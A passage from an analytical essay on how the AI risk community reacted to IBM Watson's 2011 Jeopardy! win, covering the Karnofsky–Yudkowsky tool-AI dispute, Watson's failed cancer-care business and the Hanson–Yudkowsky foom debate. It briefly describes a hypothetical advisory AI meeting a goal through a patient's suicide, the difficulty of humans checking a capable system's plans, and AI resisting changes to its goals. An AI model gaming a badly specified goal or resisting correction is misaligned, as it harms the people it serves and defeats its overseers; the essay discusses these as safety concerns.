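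The Institute saw the spread of specialised superhuman systems into new domains as a warning, while Karnofsky saw it as a reason to doubt a sudden jump to AGI. He thought such systems might, long before AGI arrived, change the world or improve people's ability to prepare so much that the Institute's current theories would be useless. Watson's win is compatible with both views and does little to show which is right.

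### The Institute's reply

Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, read a draft of the critique, and Karnofsky printed his comment at the top. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or, if incorrect, that the Institute had not answered them clearly in writing. He put the argument about tools in the second group.

Yudkowsky later replied at length, arguing that "just make suggestions" sounds safe in English but is much harder to specify in mathematics. A program that explains its plans to a person must choose among possible explanations, so its designers still have to define what makes one good. In an example he borrowed from a LessWrong member, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and commits suicide. This gets rid of the disease at no cost,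 so the program has succeeded by a badly chosen measure.

He also doubted that people could check a very capable tool's answers. If Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn and someone asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A program might propose a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, and no human could confirm that the resulting protein would fold as predicted. Watson's answers were much easier to check, usually in an encyclopedia, so Watson is a poor guide to the safety of a tool whose answers its users can't check.

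Finally, Yudkowsky denied that most software waits for human approval. A car's stability control acts without the driver's approval, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds. He concluded that designing a safe tool would require largely the same specialists as designing a safe agent. His argument about checking seems the strongest, because Karnofsky's proposal depends on a person being able to judge the plan before anyone acts on it.

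This dispute did not depend on Watson. Karnofsky and Tallinn had already covered most of the argument in their 2011 exchange, using Google Maps as the example. Neither mentioned Watson, although the exchange began less than three months after the match. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call and suggested that a company like Google or Facebook might soon produce insights that changed their view of intelligent systems, but even then nobody brought up IBM.

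Tallinn and Karnofsky disagreed about how many assumptions the tool scenario needed. Tallinn summarised Karnofsky's position as at least 99 percent confidence, barring disasters, that the first AGI would be a tool, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. If the three conditions are independent and equally likely, each needs a probability of about 99.7 percent for all three to reach 99 percent. Tallinn put the probability of all three being true at less than 10 percent. Karnofsky replied that the summary was not exactly his position but might be close enough.

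Karnofsky's organisation, GiveWell, had also taken its general position before the match. In June 2010, it published a blog post whose author believed that AI carried enormous risks and benefits but did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors (GiveWell, 2010). Karnofsky added Watson as an example in 2012.

### Tegmark's essay and the Hawking article

The physicist Max Tegmark used the match more prominently, opening his January 2014 essay "Humanity in Jeopardy" with Watson's victory. He proposed spending 1 percent of GDP on studying the singularity. If he meant US GDP, which was a little under $17 trillion in 2013, that would have been almost $170 billion a year, or roughly 240,000 times what MIRI spent in 2013.

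Shortly afterwards, Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, including AI. He had written about Watson in the essay first, but that order doesn't show that Watson's win led him to help start the institute, although this is the most tempting case for a delayed response. Tallinn, another founder, already supported the Singularity Institute before the match. A writer introducing an unfamiliar danger to a general audience also has good reason to start with a famous televised defeat, particularly when the show's name makes a pun for the title.

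Tegmark wrote another warning with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which *The Independent* published on 1 May as *Stephen Hawking* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014). They opened with *Transcendence*, a new film about a superintelligent machine. Watson appears in a list of "recent landmarks", between self-driving cars and the digital assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. They called these landmarks symptoms of an arms race in information technology, driven by unprecedented investment and maturing theory, and predicted that such achievements would probably pale beside those of the coming decades.

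The main argument was about preparation. If a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, the authors wrote, people would probably not just tell it to call on arrival and promise to leave the lights on. Yet the authors saw little serious research on AI's dangers outside a few small nonprofits, and named four, including MIRI and the new Future of Life Institute. Wei had already quoted a version of this argument by 22 April, in *We should take Skynet seriously*. Leaving *Jeopardy!* out of the list of landmarks would have made the argument no stronger or weaker.

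Hawking, Tegmark and Russell had taken up the subject before that spring. According to Moss (2014), all three were on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, one of the four nonprofits they named.

The journalist Andrew Leonard, quoted in Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*, objected that the landmarks were largely due to cheap sensors and faster data processing, and thought that real machine intelligence was hardly closer than it had been 20 years before. His explanation does not fit Watson, which had no sensors and needed more than faster processing. He was more convincing when he attributed the publicity entirely to Hawking's name. The press did not dwell on Watson either. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* mentioned Watson in the text but put Siri, which readers had on their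 phones, in the headline.

### Watson in *Superintelligence*

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) briefly mentions Watson in its opening chapter, in a survey of how well computers play various games. The survey lists *Jeopardy!* among the games at which computers had become superhuman. The book's central argument, about what a superintelligent system might do and how hard it would be to control, does not rely on Watson, and Bostrom had begun writing the book before the match.

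LessWrong members discussed the book chapter by chapter from September 2014. The first session's introduction, *Superintelligence Reading Group* (KatjaGrace, 2014), summarised the chapter's point about games as "AI is very good at playing board games" and did not mention Watson. In the comments, Grace asked whether any demonstration of AI had made a big impact on members' expectations or particularly impressed them, a question well suited to finding out whether Watson had changed anyone's mind.

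The highest-scoring answer was a demonstration by the London company DeepMind, whose program had learned to play old Atari video games from the images on the screen. Watson also came up. One member was surprised that it could handle indirect questions that would confuse many people, but thought it was as brittle and narrow as Deep Blue, and only as good as its programmers.

A second member, SteveG, drew a stronger conclusion from Watson and self-driving cars. He thought they showed that a good team of engineers with enough time could probably build a specialised system to beat the best human expert at far more kinds of tasks than people might have expected. He therefore wanted to forecast what such a team could do in ten years, to help show when people could build something dangerous.

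SteveG's argument avoids the usual objection that Watson was narrow. He had pointed out earlier in the discussion that a system could be much worse than people in some ways and still be extremely dangerous. If so, it matters less that Watson could not take on a new task by itself, because engineers could build another narrow system for that task. This is a better reason to take Watson seriously than any the Institute gave in its 2011 appeal.

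A third member disagreed, calling Watson a "billion dollar stunt" and an expert system of a kind that had existed for decades. The member said it would have been impressive only if it had shown signs of consciousness, compassion or moral intuition, and that anyone with enough money could have been sure of success. The last claim is hard to accept, given how little the IBM team achieved in its first months of work. Asking for consciousness also does not address SteveG's concern, because a system could be dangerous without being conscious. Other readers gave the comment a negative score.

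### Looking for a changed mind

A mention of Watson is weak evidence that it influenced the author, because the match was so famous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an author whose views Watson had changed would mention it 90 percent of the time, and that any other author writing about progress in AI would mention it 50 percent of the time. A mention would then multiply the odds of influence by only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. That would raise a 2 percent chance that Watson had influenced a particular author to about 3.5 percent.

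A memoir, interview or donor's statement describing how the match changed someone's beliefs and actions would be much better evidence, but none is known. SteveG's comment comes closest, but he also credited self-driving cars, and he described a change in what people might expect of engineers rather than a decision to donate or take up research.

People who explained how they became concerned gave reasons other than Watson. Tallinn told Karnofsky in 2011 that the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, whose author had become interested in the subject around 2007, collected statements by leading researchers. One of them, Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, had taken the possibility of superhuman AI very seriously since 2006. He credited books such as Kurzweil's *The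 Singularity Is Near* and the progress he had seen in his own fields, computer vision and robotics.

People's accounts of what first influenced them are not entirely reliable, since they forget and tend to remember a book or a friend better than a news story. Watson may have made some readers more willing to listen when Tegmark or Hawking warned them three years later. Such influence would be almost impossible to trace, and someone else would still have had to make the argument.

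## What became of Watson, and did it prove the unimpressed right?

IBM spent about ten years trying to turn Watson's fame into a medical business, then sold much of that business for roughly a quarter of what it had cost. People who were unimpressed by the *Jeopardy!* win have a good case that events proved them right on one point, because the methods that won the match did not carry over to medicine. The failure of a product for cancer doctors is weak evidence that they were right on most other points.

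### From the quiz show to the hospital

IBM announced its medical plans soon after the match. According to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*, four organisations were developing their own versions of Watson with IBM by about 2012: the Cleveland Clinic, the insurer WellPoint and two leading cancer hospitals, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and MD Anderson in Houston. In January 2014 IBM set up a separate business unit for Watson, with $1 billion to invest and a planned staff of 2,000. Ginni Rometty, the chief executive, wanted Watson to bring in $10 billion a year within ten years.

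The idea seemed reasonable. The medical literature doubles about every five years, no doctor can keep up with it, and Watson had searched a large store of text in seconds. Watson could also show its evidence and confidence for each answer, which would give a doctor some basis for rejecting a bad one.

MD Anderson's project collapsed first. In June 2012 the hospital signed a contract with IBM for the Oncology Expert Advisor, a system that would read patient records and research and help ordinary cancer doctors match the care given by the hospital's specialists. The University of Texas, which the hospital is part of, published an audit of the project in January 2017. Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* gives the total cost as more than $62.1 million. The trade publication CIO reported that almost $40 million went to IBM and over $21 million to the consultancy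 PwC, nearly all of it without board approval.

The hospital extended IBM's contract 12 times and kept enlarging the task. The project began with one kind of leukaemia, expanded to five more after eight months, and added lung cancer two years later. In 2016 MD Anderson switched to a new medical records system, and nobody adapted the Advisor to it. IBM ended its support that September, when the Advisor was still not in clinical use.

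The auditors examined contracts and purchasing, and warned that their report was not an opinion on how well the system worked. According to MM+M, IBM defended the Advisor, telling Forbes that its recommendations agreed with experts 90 percent of the time. Yet IBM had agreed with the university that the system was not ready for use on patients. The audit is good evidence that the hospital managed the project badly, but it doesn't show how much of the failure came from the technology.

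IBM's main medical product was Watson for Oncology, which it developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering and began selling around 2014. A doctor or nurse entered a patient's details, and the system sorted possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", with articles to support its choices. In September 2017 the medical news site STAT published an investigation of the product, which Scientific American reprinted as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. More than 50 hospitals had agreements to use the system, but only two in the United States had adopted it.

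STAT's reporters found that Watson's treatment recommendations came entirely from the choices of a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering. Watson searched the medical literature only for articles to show beside a recommendation, and these did not always fit the patient. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, normally used drugs called taxanes only when the cancer had reached the lymph nodes. Watson sometimes recommended a taxane for patients whose cancer had not spread that far, supported the choice with a study of patients whose cancer had, and could not explain why.

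STAT reported on Watson again in July 2018, using slides that Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, had presented inside the company a year earlier. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) gives a detailed summary. One or two doctors, probably per cancer type, had trained the system on a few invented cases. In one example, Watson recommended giving a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding a drug whose label warns against its use in such patients. A doctor in Florida had told IBM that his hospital bought the system for marketing and couldn't use it for most cases.

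Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed these examples came from tests, not from advice about actual patients. It also defended using invented cases, on the grounds that old records may reflect outdated treatment. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, reported IBM's statement that it had since improved the system and that 230 hospitals used its cancer and genetics products. Morris added that no patients had come to harm. These points fairly answer the most alarming reading of the slides, but not the complaint that doctors found the system of little use.

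Healthcare Dive reported in 2018 that IBM had laid off workers at Watson Health and was shrinking part of its hospital business. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell much of the unit to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm. The sale included MarketScan, a database of insurance claims, and Micromedex, a drug reference (Francisco Partners, 2022). The price was reportedly more than $1 billion, while IBM had spent about $4 billion on the unit. According to SiliconANGLE's *IBM sells assets from Watson Health business to Francisco Partners* (2022), Watson Health had annual revenue of about $1 billion and was losing money.

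The sale price is a poor measure of what the quiz machine's technology was worth. IBM had acquired MarketScan and Micromedex in 2016, when it bought the data company Truven for $2.6 billion. Ridley pointed out in *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* that the sale did not include the core Watson technology.

IBM revived the Watson name in 2023 for watsonx, a set of products for companies that want to build applications on large language models, including IBM's own. IBM was still selling watsonx in 2025. Large language models work so differently from DeepQA, the system that beat Jennings, that the success or failure of watsonx is not evidence about DeepQA.

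### What the favourable studies measured

One of the most favourable studies of Watson for Oncology came from a hospital in Bengaluru, India. In *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018) compared the system with the hospital's tumour board, a group of specialists who decide on treatment together. The board had recommended treatments for 638 breast cancers between 2014 and 2016, and Watson processed the same cases in 2016. Where the two disagreed, the board reconsidered the case in a blinded review, because new drugs and guidelines might have changed its view. The researchers counted a case as agreement if the board's choice was in Watson's top two categories. By this measure, the two agreed in 93 percent of cases.

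Three of the eleven authors worked for IBM's health division, and a fourth had retired from IBM. One of the three was Norden, who presented the critical slides. Their involvement doesn't make the result wrong, but two features of the design made high agreement easier to reach. Choices outside Watson's top category could count as agreement, and the board's choice was in the top category in only 62 percent of cases. The board also reconsidered only the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, so changing its mind could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

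The review of disagreements probably raised the agreement rate substantially. In an earlier analysis at the same hospital, IBM found that Watson agreed with the board's original decisions 73 percent of the time. If the same figure applies to the final study, the review turned about three-quarters of the disagreements into agreements. If the board had also reviewed the cases where it originally agreed with Watson, and had moved away from Watson's advice in a tenth of them, agreement would have been about 86 percent, which is still high.

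Results elsewhere varied widely. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies of systems that recommend cancer treatments, 26 of them on Watson for Oncology. Some of the results it lists are below. The studies counted agreement in different ways, so only large differences are meaningful.

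| System | Cancer and country | Patients | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson for Oncology | Breast, India | 638 | 93% |
| Watson for Oncology | Breast, South Korea | 95 | 23% |
| Watson for Oncology | Stomach, China | 42 | 12% |
| EasyOncology | Prostate, Germany | 1,873 | 99% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | Breast, Germany | 10 | 16% |
| ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | Prostate, Switzerland | 171 | 93% |

Much of the variation came from local circumstances. In one South Korean study, agreement on advanced colorectal cancer fell from 64 to 20 percent after insurance began to cover newer drugs, because Watson kept ranking the older ones first. EasyOncology, which had the highest agreement, is a decision tree that follows a fixed series of questions taken from published guidelines. Evidently, a system doesn't need anything like DeepQA to agree with the doctors when guidelines cover a case well.

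Even perfect agreement would not show that Watson helped anyone. If it always recommends what the doctors would have chosen anyway, patients get the same treatment and do equally well. Any benefit has to come from the disagreements. Let *d* be the share of patients for whom Watson and the doctors disagree, and *q* the share of those disagreements in which Watson has the better treatment. For simplicity, let *g* be both the average gain from switching to a better treatment and the average loss from switching to a worse one. If the doctors always follow Watson, the average patient's outcome changes by

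*d*(*qg* − (1 − *q*)*g*) = *dg*(2*q* − 1).

This is positive only if Watson is right in more than half of the disagreements. A study of agreement measures *d* but not *q*. With 93 percent agreement, *d* is 7 percent, or about 45 of the 638 patients in Bengaluru, and only those 45 could have gained or lost. In an unpublished Danish study, doctors agreed with Watson in about 33 percent of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy it. That was probably sensible, but the agreement rate alone could not show whether the doctors or Watson were right.

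Doctors' agreement with Watson may also reflect shared habits. In the American study reported in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, one of the three breast cancer experts had previously worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering. She chose Watson's recommended option in 84 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent for the others. A difference this size could be chance, but we would also expect it if Watson had learned that hospital's preferences.

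These studies are more useful for judging Watson in places without specialists. STAT described a hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists and followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100 percent of the time. Without Watson, general doctors there would have relied on their own judgement, so a system that reliably reproduced specialists' choices might well have improved treatment.

Three studies in Wu and colleagues' review did look at survival. In one, stomach cancer patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the rest. But nobody had assigned the treatments at random. Patients who are too ill for standard treatment are more likely to get something Watson didn't recommend, and more likely to die early. Wu and colleagues raise a similar problem with the colorectal cancer results, where advanced disease was associated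 with both lower agreement with Watson and shorter survival.

A trial that randomly assigned some doctors to use Watson and others to work without it could have distinguished between these explanations. IBM had not run one by the time of STAT's first investigation. Norden dismissed the need for it, asking whether anyone had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison fails because everyone knows what happens to people who jump without a parachute, whereas most patients would have had competent doctors even without Watson.

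### Why the quiz methods did not carry over

DeepQA looked for short answers, which many medical questions don't have. Mike Barborak, a software engineer on Watson, gave IEEE Spectrum the example of a patient who hands over hundreds of pages of records and asks what is wrong. He said this was not a good question for Watson. The writers of a *Jeopardy!* clue have already picked out the relevant facts and put them into a sentence or two. A doctor has to find the relevant facts first, and the answer may be a series of treatments, each depending on how the patient responds to the last.

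Watson also had trouble reading the records. Lynda Chin, who led the MD Anderson project, told STAT that her team had spent countless hours trying to get Watson to handle abbreviations, mistakes and different writing styles. At the Cleveland Clinic, the physician Neil Mehta was training another version of Watson to condense records into a form that doctors and software could use. "We are not there yet," he said in 2015.

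The most serious difficulty was probably the lack of known right answers in cancer treatment. IBM could train Watson for Jeopardy! on thousands of past clues and their answers, but each cancer patient receives one course of treatment, and nobody can see how the same patient would have done on another.

Researchers can compare groups of similar patients, but the groups quickly become small. Chin pointed out that even 10,000 lung cancer patients is not a very big number. If ten yes-or-no characteristics affect which of four treatments is best, there are 2¹⁰ × 4 = 4,096 combinations of patient type and treatment, with an average of fewer than three patients in each. Researchers can use statistical models to share information between similar groups, but they then have to assume that what holds for one group also holds for the next.

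IBM got around this by using the doctors' own choices as the right answers, so Watson for Oncology could at best imitate Memorial Sloan Kettering. This approach also required experts to repeat much of the work for each disease, and after nearly six years they had trained Watson in only seven types of cancer. Keeping it up to date was hard too. Mark Kris, the lead trainer, recalled that one conference presentation had changed the treatment of advanced lung cancer worldwide within a week, and said that Watson couldn't change that fast.

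IEEE Spectrum pointed out that AI researchers tended to look down on the medical programs of the 1970s, in which people wrote out an expert's knowledge as rules, yet the medical versions of Watson were attempting something similar.

In Watson for Oncology, IBM replaced DeepQA's central step, in which evidence from text decides the answer, with instructions from doctors. The product was therefore not a direct test of DeepQA, and its poor results are weaker evidence about the method than they first appear. But IBM had good reason to use its famous method if it could, so its decision to rely on doctors instead is fairly strong evidence that the method did not transfer.

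Bad management made things worse. In Language Log's *Ouch*, the linguist Mark Liberman concluded from his dealings with IBM that most of its researchers understood what the technology could do, but that its managers didn't really understand their publicity triumph and were rushing to make money from it. An IBM sales representative had tried to sell him Watson for analysing diagnostic interviews for autism, though neither of them knew of anyone who had done this successfully. Liberman had already tried IBM's speech software on such recordings and found that it couldn't reliably tell who was speaking.

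### What the failure can prove

The sceptics of 2011 made several claims, and Watson's commercial history supports some much better than others. It clearly supports the claim that Watson could not take on new tasks without a great deal of human work. Those who said so in 2011 deserve credit, because IBM's published account of the design already gave good reasons to believe it.

Kasparov's worry about medicine also looks well founded. He had feared a medical equivalent of "Toronto", and Watson came close to one when it recommended a dangerous drug for a bleeding patient, though only in testing. Langford had expected useful applications in specialised fields within a few years, which was too optimistic, at least about cancer.

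Watson's later record in hospitals does not support the claim that the win was not much of an advance, because it does not change how far DeepQA had outperformed PIQUANT. IBM never sold Deep Blue as a chess program, yet nobody concludes that chess computers had not improved. A company can fail to find a use for a real advance, or can choose the wrong use, as IBM probably did.

Watson's later failure in medicine cannot explain why people were unimpressed in 2011, because it had not happened yet. IBM had not signed its contract with MD Anderson, and the audit of that project was six years away. People who were unimpressed by the match may have had good reasons, or they may have been lucky. The LessWrong member who dismissed Watson as "heuristic database lookups" reached a conclusion that later seemed right, but looking up facts was the part of the job that Watson did well. Its trouble in medicine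 came from messy records, missing answers and the labour of training.

Whether the unimpressed seem right also depends on when one looks back. In 2019, Watson's troubles seemed to confirm that machines were still a long way from handling ordinary language. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher quoted in Liberman's post, said that year that programs had improved greatly in five years but were "still incredibly worse than humans". Less than four years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many people were soon asking it open-ended questions and getting fluent, often correct answers.

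### The route that worked

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers to make the model better at predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions. Unlike Watson, the model produces its answer piece by piece, without a list of candidates or dozens of hand-written scoring programs, and it can attempt a new kind of puzzle from a description in words.

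Many chatbots still follow DeepQA's general outline, searching the web or a set of documents for evidence before they answer. But in these chatbots, a language model processes the text and generates the answer.

The cancer studies show how much more easily this approach moves to a new field. Nobody built ChatGPT or Claude specifically for oncology, yet the better results in Wu and colleagues' review match those of Watson for Oncology, which had taken specialists years to train. But many of these studies were tiny, and the older ChatGPT-3.5 often did badly. The studies also measured agreement with doctors, which was the main weakness of the Watson studies. Wu and colleagues searched for studies in February 2025, so their review includes none of the much stronger models released since.

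The success of language models shows that the sceptics were only partly right. The researcher on LessWrong who suspected that Watson was heading for a "local maximum" seems to have been right, though they later became less sure. But the same researcher expected a general method to need a proper grammar and parser, and language models learned to handle language without either. Watson's methods were limited, but anyone who concluded from this that machines would not master language for many decades was wrong.

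Goertzel was more hopeful in 2011, predicting that Watson's descendants would stop making its stupid mistakes within ten years. If he meant systems that IBM developed from Watson, he was wrong. The worst recommendations of Watson for Oncology, the best known of these systems, were more serious mistakes than any on a quiz show.

If "descendants" covers any later system that answers questions, he was closer, but still too early. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, could answer a wide range of trivia questions but gave absurd answers to simple ones. Later models made fewer such mistakes but still made things up. Wu and colleagues describe a study of 138 sarcoma cases in which ChatGPT-4o, released in 2024, gave generally relevant advice but sometimes presented invented information as fact. Watson at least had a confidence estimate to keep it from buzzing in when its evidence was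 poor.

Goertzel's more basic prediction, that Watson's way of matching text would not lead to general intelligence, has held up much better. The most general systems since then have come from language models, and DeepQA contributed little to them.

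## Was the weak response due to the community's size or its judgement?

Judgement explains the missing research better than size does. A short study of what Watson's win implied about the pace of AI would have needed few of the Singularity Institute's resources, and many people in the AI risk community had reasons to think the win unimportant. But size probably mattered too, because the community had so few researchers, and so many of them shared one theory of how AI would become dangerous, that hardly anyone was left to disagree and do the study anyway.

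"Judgement" could mean an opinion about Watson in particular, or a general theory on which successes like Watson's hardly matter. People outside the community may also not have been ready to listen. Including the community's size, there are four possible explanations, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Too few people and too little money | People who wanted to follow up the win but could not afford to |
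| A judgement that Watson was narrow | Specific criticisms of its methods, and more interest in systems with more general ones |
| A theory on which such milestones hardly matter | Little interest in any success of this kind, and research on self-improving systems instead |
| No outside audience | Attempts to use Watson as a warning, which outsiders ignored |

More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, a lack of listeners might explain why no donors or recruits arrived, but it cannot explain why people already at the Institute did no research on Watson.

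### Was the community too small?

Money was not the main constraint. When Karnofsky interviewed the Institute's staff in February 2011, they had no immediate plans for more funding. Possible uses for it included Michael Vassar's panel of experts, which might have been separate from the Institute, and better living and working quarters. The staff also liked to keep a small surplus in case they met someone they wanted to hire. In the May 2011 call that Karnofsky and Tallinn published, Tallinn said the Institute seemed to have enough money for its current work, though he wanted it to think about how to expand its search for answers.

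In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky recalled the organisation's "funding-starved early days". He gave no dates and may have meant the years before 2011.

Researchers were scarcer than money. The Institute did not yet have the team it would need to build a Friendly AI, and Tallinn knew of only two to five safety-conscious research groups, depending on how one counted.

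But a study of Watson did not need a large team. The Institute had about four people working mainly on AI, so a month of one person's time was about 2 percent of their combined time for the year. At Anna Salamon's salary, that month would have cost $3,000. The Institute was able to plan a review of the research on diet, so it could have found a month for Watson if it had thought the question important.

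Size could still have mattered through chance. Suppose that each researcher independently has a 5 percent chance of finding a given milestone interesting enough to study. The chance that at least one of *n* researchers studies it is then

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

This is about 19 percent for four researchers, 79 percent for 30, and almost 100 percent for 400. With these invented numbers, a very small community would usually ignore a milestone like Watson even if nobody in it was biased against such milestones.

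The calculation assumes that people make up their minds independently. The Institute's researchers worked closely together and agreed on many things, so hiring a few more people like them might have made little difference.

### Was it a considered judgement?

The 2011 LessWrong threads partly fit the idea that people had considered Watson and found it narrow. Several members made specific criticisms of its methods, and one changed their mind after looking through IBM's overview paper. Others seem to have relied on a general impression of how such a machine must work. The Institute published no analysis, only the label "merely a narrow AI" in Muehlhauser's draft.

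People did not need a theory about intelligence explosions to be unimpressed by Watson. A writer for The New Atlantis thought Deep Blue had been a remarkable innovation in AI methods but Watson was not, because it was mostly search-engine technology with some basic language processing added.

Another argument was that earlier systems and methods had also seemed to promise real AI, but it had not followed soon after any of them. *Watson On Jeopardy* (Lubkin, 2011), a message sent to a futurist mailing list six days after the match ended, quotes Richard Loosemore's list of these. His examples include machine translation in the 1960s, SHRDLU (a program that could discuss toy blocks), the programming language Prolog, expert systems (which apply rules taken from human specialists) and the neural networks of the late 1980s.

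This is a good reason to be cautious about Watson, but a weaker reason to ignore it. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a short record, puts the chance of success at 1 in 7 after five failures in five tries. Someone who expected AGI to threaten everyone's life would want to look into a 1 in 7 chance. The rule is crude, and the true chance was probably much lower, but five disappointments are too few to show that.

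### A few insights or many small ones?

The theory that made milestones seem unimportant is clearest in a long argument between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts from 2008 and the transcript of a live debate on 29 June 2011. "Foom" is slang for a sudden, enormous rise in an AI's abilities.

Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team finds some deep new insights, combines them with published work, and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, which starts an intelligence explosion. Judging from what cognitive scientists already understood, he guessed that building such an AI would take about ten more major insights.

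Yudkowsky's main evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their ancestors separated about five million years ago, too recently for evolution to have built much complicated new machinery, and the two brains have almost the same areas. Yet only humans do science. He concluded that a fairly small change in a mind's design can produce an enormous change in what it can do.

Hanson thought that most useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which accumulate in a large community of people who build and use them. He compared a mind to New York, which works well because of the countless particular things in it. A new city in a desert would attract few people, even with a better street plan. Similarly, he thought a machine alone in a basement would start far behind a world of people who copy one another's improvements. He attributed human dominance mainly to language, which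 lets people pass on what they learn. Hanson still gave Yudkowsky's scenario a small chance, and was glad that someone was working on it.

They were arguing about whether one project could leave everyone else behind, but the answer also affects how much we can learn from Watson. If AGI will come from many small improvements, IBM had just made some of them. But if it depends on a few missing insights, a company can improve a quiz machine for years without getting closer to them, and they may arrive with little warning.

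In June 2010, eight months before the match, a LessWrong member pointed out that Watson seemed to support Hanson because it had "no single key insight". The member quoted Ferrucci, who said that a new algorithm had once improved Watson's performance by 10 or 15 percent, but that half a percent was now a good improvement. Hanson made the same point in a blog post on 3 July 2011, four days after the live debate, citing Watson as a recent success that combined many small contributions. Neither debater had brought it up during the debate.

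They were right about how IBM built Watson, but this was weak evidence about general intelligence. Yudkowsky could have replied that IBM needed so many small pieces because nobody had the key insights. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system like Watson had a 90 percent chance of being a collection of small pieces if Hanson was right, and a 70 percent chance if Yudkowsky was. Someone who began undecided would then go from 50 to about 56 percent confident that Hanson was right.

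Yudkowsky's theory fits the Institute's research plans well, but its publicity less well. The theory correctly predicts that the Institute would work on self-improving systems and show little curiosity about DeepQA. But an organisation that thought such milestones hardly mattered had no good reason to base an appeal on Watson, or to open its strategic plan by observing that machines surpass people in new domains every year. The most likely explanation is that the staff considered Watson useful for attracting attention but not for deciding what to study, though nobody at the Institute is known to have said so.

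### Amodei's doubt

During the May 2011 call, Dario Amodei questioned whether the Institute's work would be relevant to what companies like Google and Facebook might produce. He found the terms "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI vague, and thought it most likely that these concepts would not apply at all to what actually happened.

Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one very different from what they imagined, and that the actions they thought would defuse it might be the most likely to set it off. Karnofsky added that people who know nothing about bombs may not be able to help the bomb squad and should spend their effort elsewhere. He had said earlier that the Institute's task was a bit like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use.

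Tallinn thought that even badly timed work was much better than doing nothing, because he put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. He expected the important discoveries to come more from neuroscientists and AGI startups than from large companies, with the possible exception of Google.

Both were partly right about where the discoveries would come from. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT. OpenAI, which began as a small nonprofit laboratory, built ChatGPT.

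Amodei's doubt about concepts also looks reasonable given what safety researchers now do. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations by subject and estimates how many full-time workers each has. Only eight of the 604 people in technical work are in "agent foundations", the category that includes MIRI's theoretical research, after MIRI's technical programme closed in 2024. Far more people study language models or the inner workings of neural networks. The theory attracted few researchers, but that does not show it was wrong. Like the Institute, researchers still worry that an AI might resist changes to its goals, but they can now test real systems for this.

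The call suggests that Watson could have been useful in 2011 even to someone who thought it was a dead end. Watson was a detailed public example of how a large company built an advanced AI system, and the Institute could have asked which of its own ideas about Friendly AI applied to such a system.

### Was anyone outside ready to listen?

Few experts took the Institute's arguments seriously in 2011. Karnofsky told its staff in February that the people best placed to work on the problem were "more or less ignoring you". In the live debate, Hanson said that senior AI researchers mostly agreed with him that a sudden explosion in AI's abilities was very unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that he could name researchers who took the opposite view, and that he would like to see a poll. Hanson then cited a panel of the main American association for AI research, which had found the idea implausible.

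There were exceptions. Before he became a donor, Tallinn spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas, but didn't find one. He also quoted Moshe Looks, the lead AGI developer at Google, who told the Oxford conference in January that AI developers really should listen to Yudkowsky.

The live debate, held at the New York trading firm Jane Street Capital, shows that some outsiders would listen. The audience voted 45 to 40 for Yudkowsky's side beforehand and 33 to 32 against it afterwards. Both sides lost votes, and the number of people with no opinion rose. Traders who attend a talk about superhuman AI are an unusual group, so the votes are weak evidence of what the general public thought. But the audience members were intelligent people outside the field, and many found the idea at least plausible.

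The lack of an audience probably helps explain why so few new donors and researchers arrived. It is hard to know how much, because the Institute barely tried to use Watson as a warning. It mentioned the win in one sentence of its appeal, and the talks on Watson at its conference were about progress, business and losing to a machine. If the public had heard a clear argument linking Watson to the dangers of AI and ignored it, this explanation would have much better support.

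### Being right about Watson

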